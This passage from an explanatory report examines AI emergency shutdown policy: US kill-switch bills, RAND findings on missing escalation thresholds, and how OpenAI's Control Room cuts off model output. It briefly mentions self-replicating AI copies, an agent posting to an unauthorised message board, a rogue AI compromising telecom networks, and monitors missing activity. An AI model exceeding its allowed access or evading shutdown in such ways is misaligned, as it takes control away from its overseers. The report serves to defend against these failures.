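The bill's coverage is narrow, however. It applies only to a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earns its operator at least $500 million a year. The small models that spread in laboratory tests would not qualify. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill would probably not have triggered it. The 26 deaths in RAND's scenario exceed the bill's threshold of 10, but in the first turn nobody could have established that an AI had caused them.

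Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If copies of an AI doubled every ten days, their number would almost triple in that time.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion, and "far more likely" to use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do the required minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, given how long attribution took in November. It is a weaker objection to requiring developers to maintain a working off switch, because they could use it without waiting for the government.

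Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act or its closest rival, the AI Emergency Button Act. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked an attempt by the Republican senator John Kennedy to advance his Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent.

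### Plans that lack a threshold

Legal power to order a cut-off is of little use if officials have not agreed when to use it. In a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that companies' safety frameworks did not agree on how to escalate a risk. They recommend that developers define their procedures in advance and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, which is the fall in e described above.

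In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues call for wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, but most of their advice applies before an incident. They recommend considering where an organisation uses an AI, what resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do, then removing whatever it does not need. Such limits can reduce the possible loss and make a later cut-off more effective. They also warn that vague definitions could lead people to raise the alarm over minor incidents and make the public sceptical of serious ones.

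*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing shows that the authorities take the possibility seriously, but it does not settle who would disconnect what, or on what evidence.

### Automatic triggers and human approval

OpenAI has published the most specific procedure, although it covers only the company's own systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and Control Room, the system that stops research jobs, takes up to 35 more seconds.

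The sequence can therefore take just over an hour, and the switch accounts for about 1% of it. OpenAI wants to reduce the switch's 35 seconds to zero, but letting the monitors act without waiting for staff could save half an hour. The company told Congress on 2 September that it was working towards this for problems that are serious enough, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*. Control Room already accepts instructions from monitoring systems as well as from people, but a faster cut-off would not help with activity that the monitors miss.

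ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how Control Room works. Each research job receives an identification number. Before the model answers a request from a job, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still valid. If a person or monitor has stopped the job, the software rejects the request. The job's code keeps running, but it gets no further output from the model. Output also stops if Control Room fails.

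That last feature is sensible for research, where a fault in the switch means some staff lose a few hours of work. It would be dangerous in a hospital that relied on the model, because a broken switch would cut off the service just as a real emergency would. An automatic trigger for a national network would be riskier still. A one-day false alarm could cost an economy like that of the United States about $23 billion. An enemy who learned what set off the trigger could also cause a shutdown deliberately.

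Requiring human approval prevents some of these mistakes, but people may not act, and their orders may not reach those who have to carry them out. The OpenAI team that saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in May did nothing about it. Players in one of RAND's runs pointed out that by the time anyone ordered a cut-off, a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system.

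OpenAI's 30-minute rule reduces the danger of hesitation, because staff who cannot decide are supposed to pause the activity. Other developers could adopt the same default for hosted systems, where a mistaken pause does little harm. A national network has to stay connected by default until a person orders otherwise, so it is especially important for governments to agree beforehand how much evidence is enough to justify a cut-off, and who can give the order if the responsible minister is out of reach.
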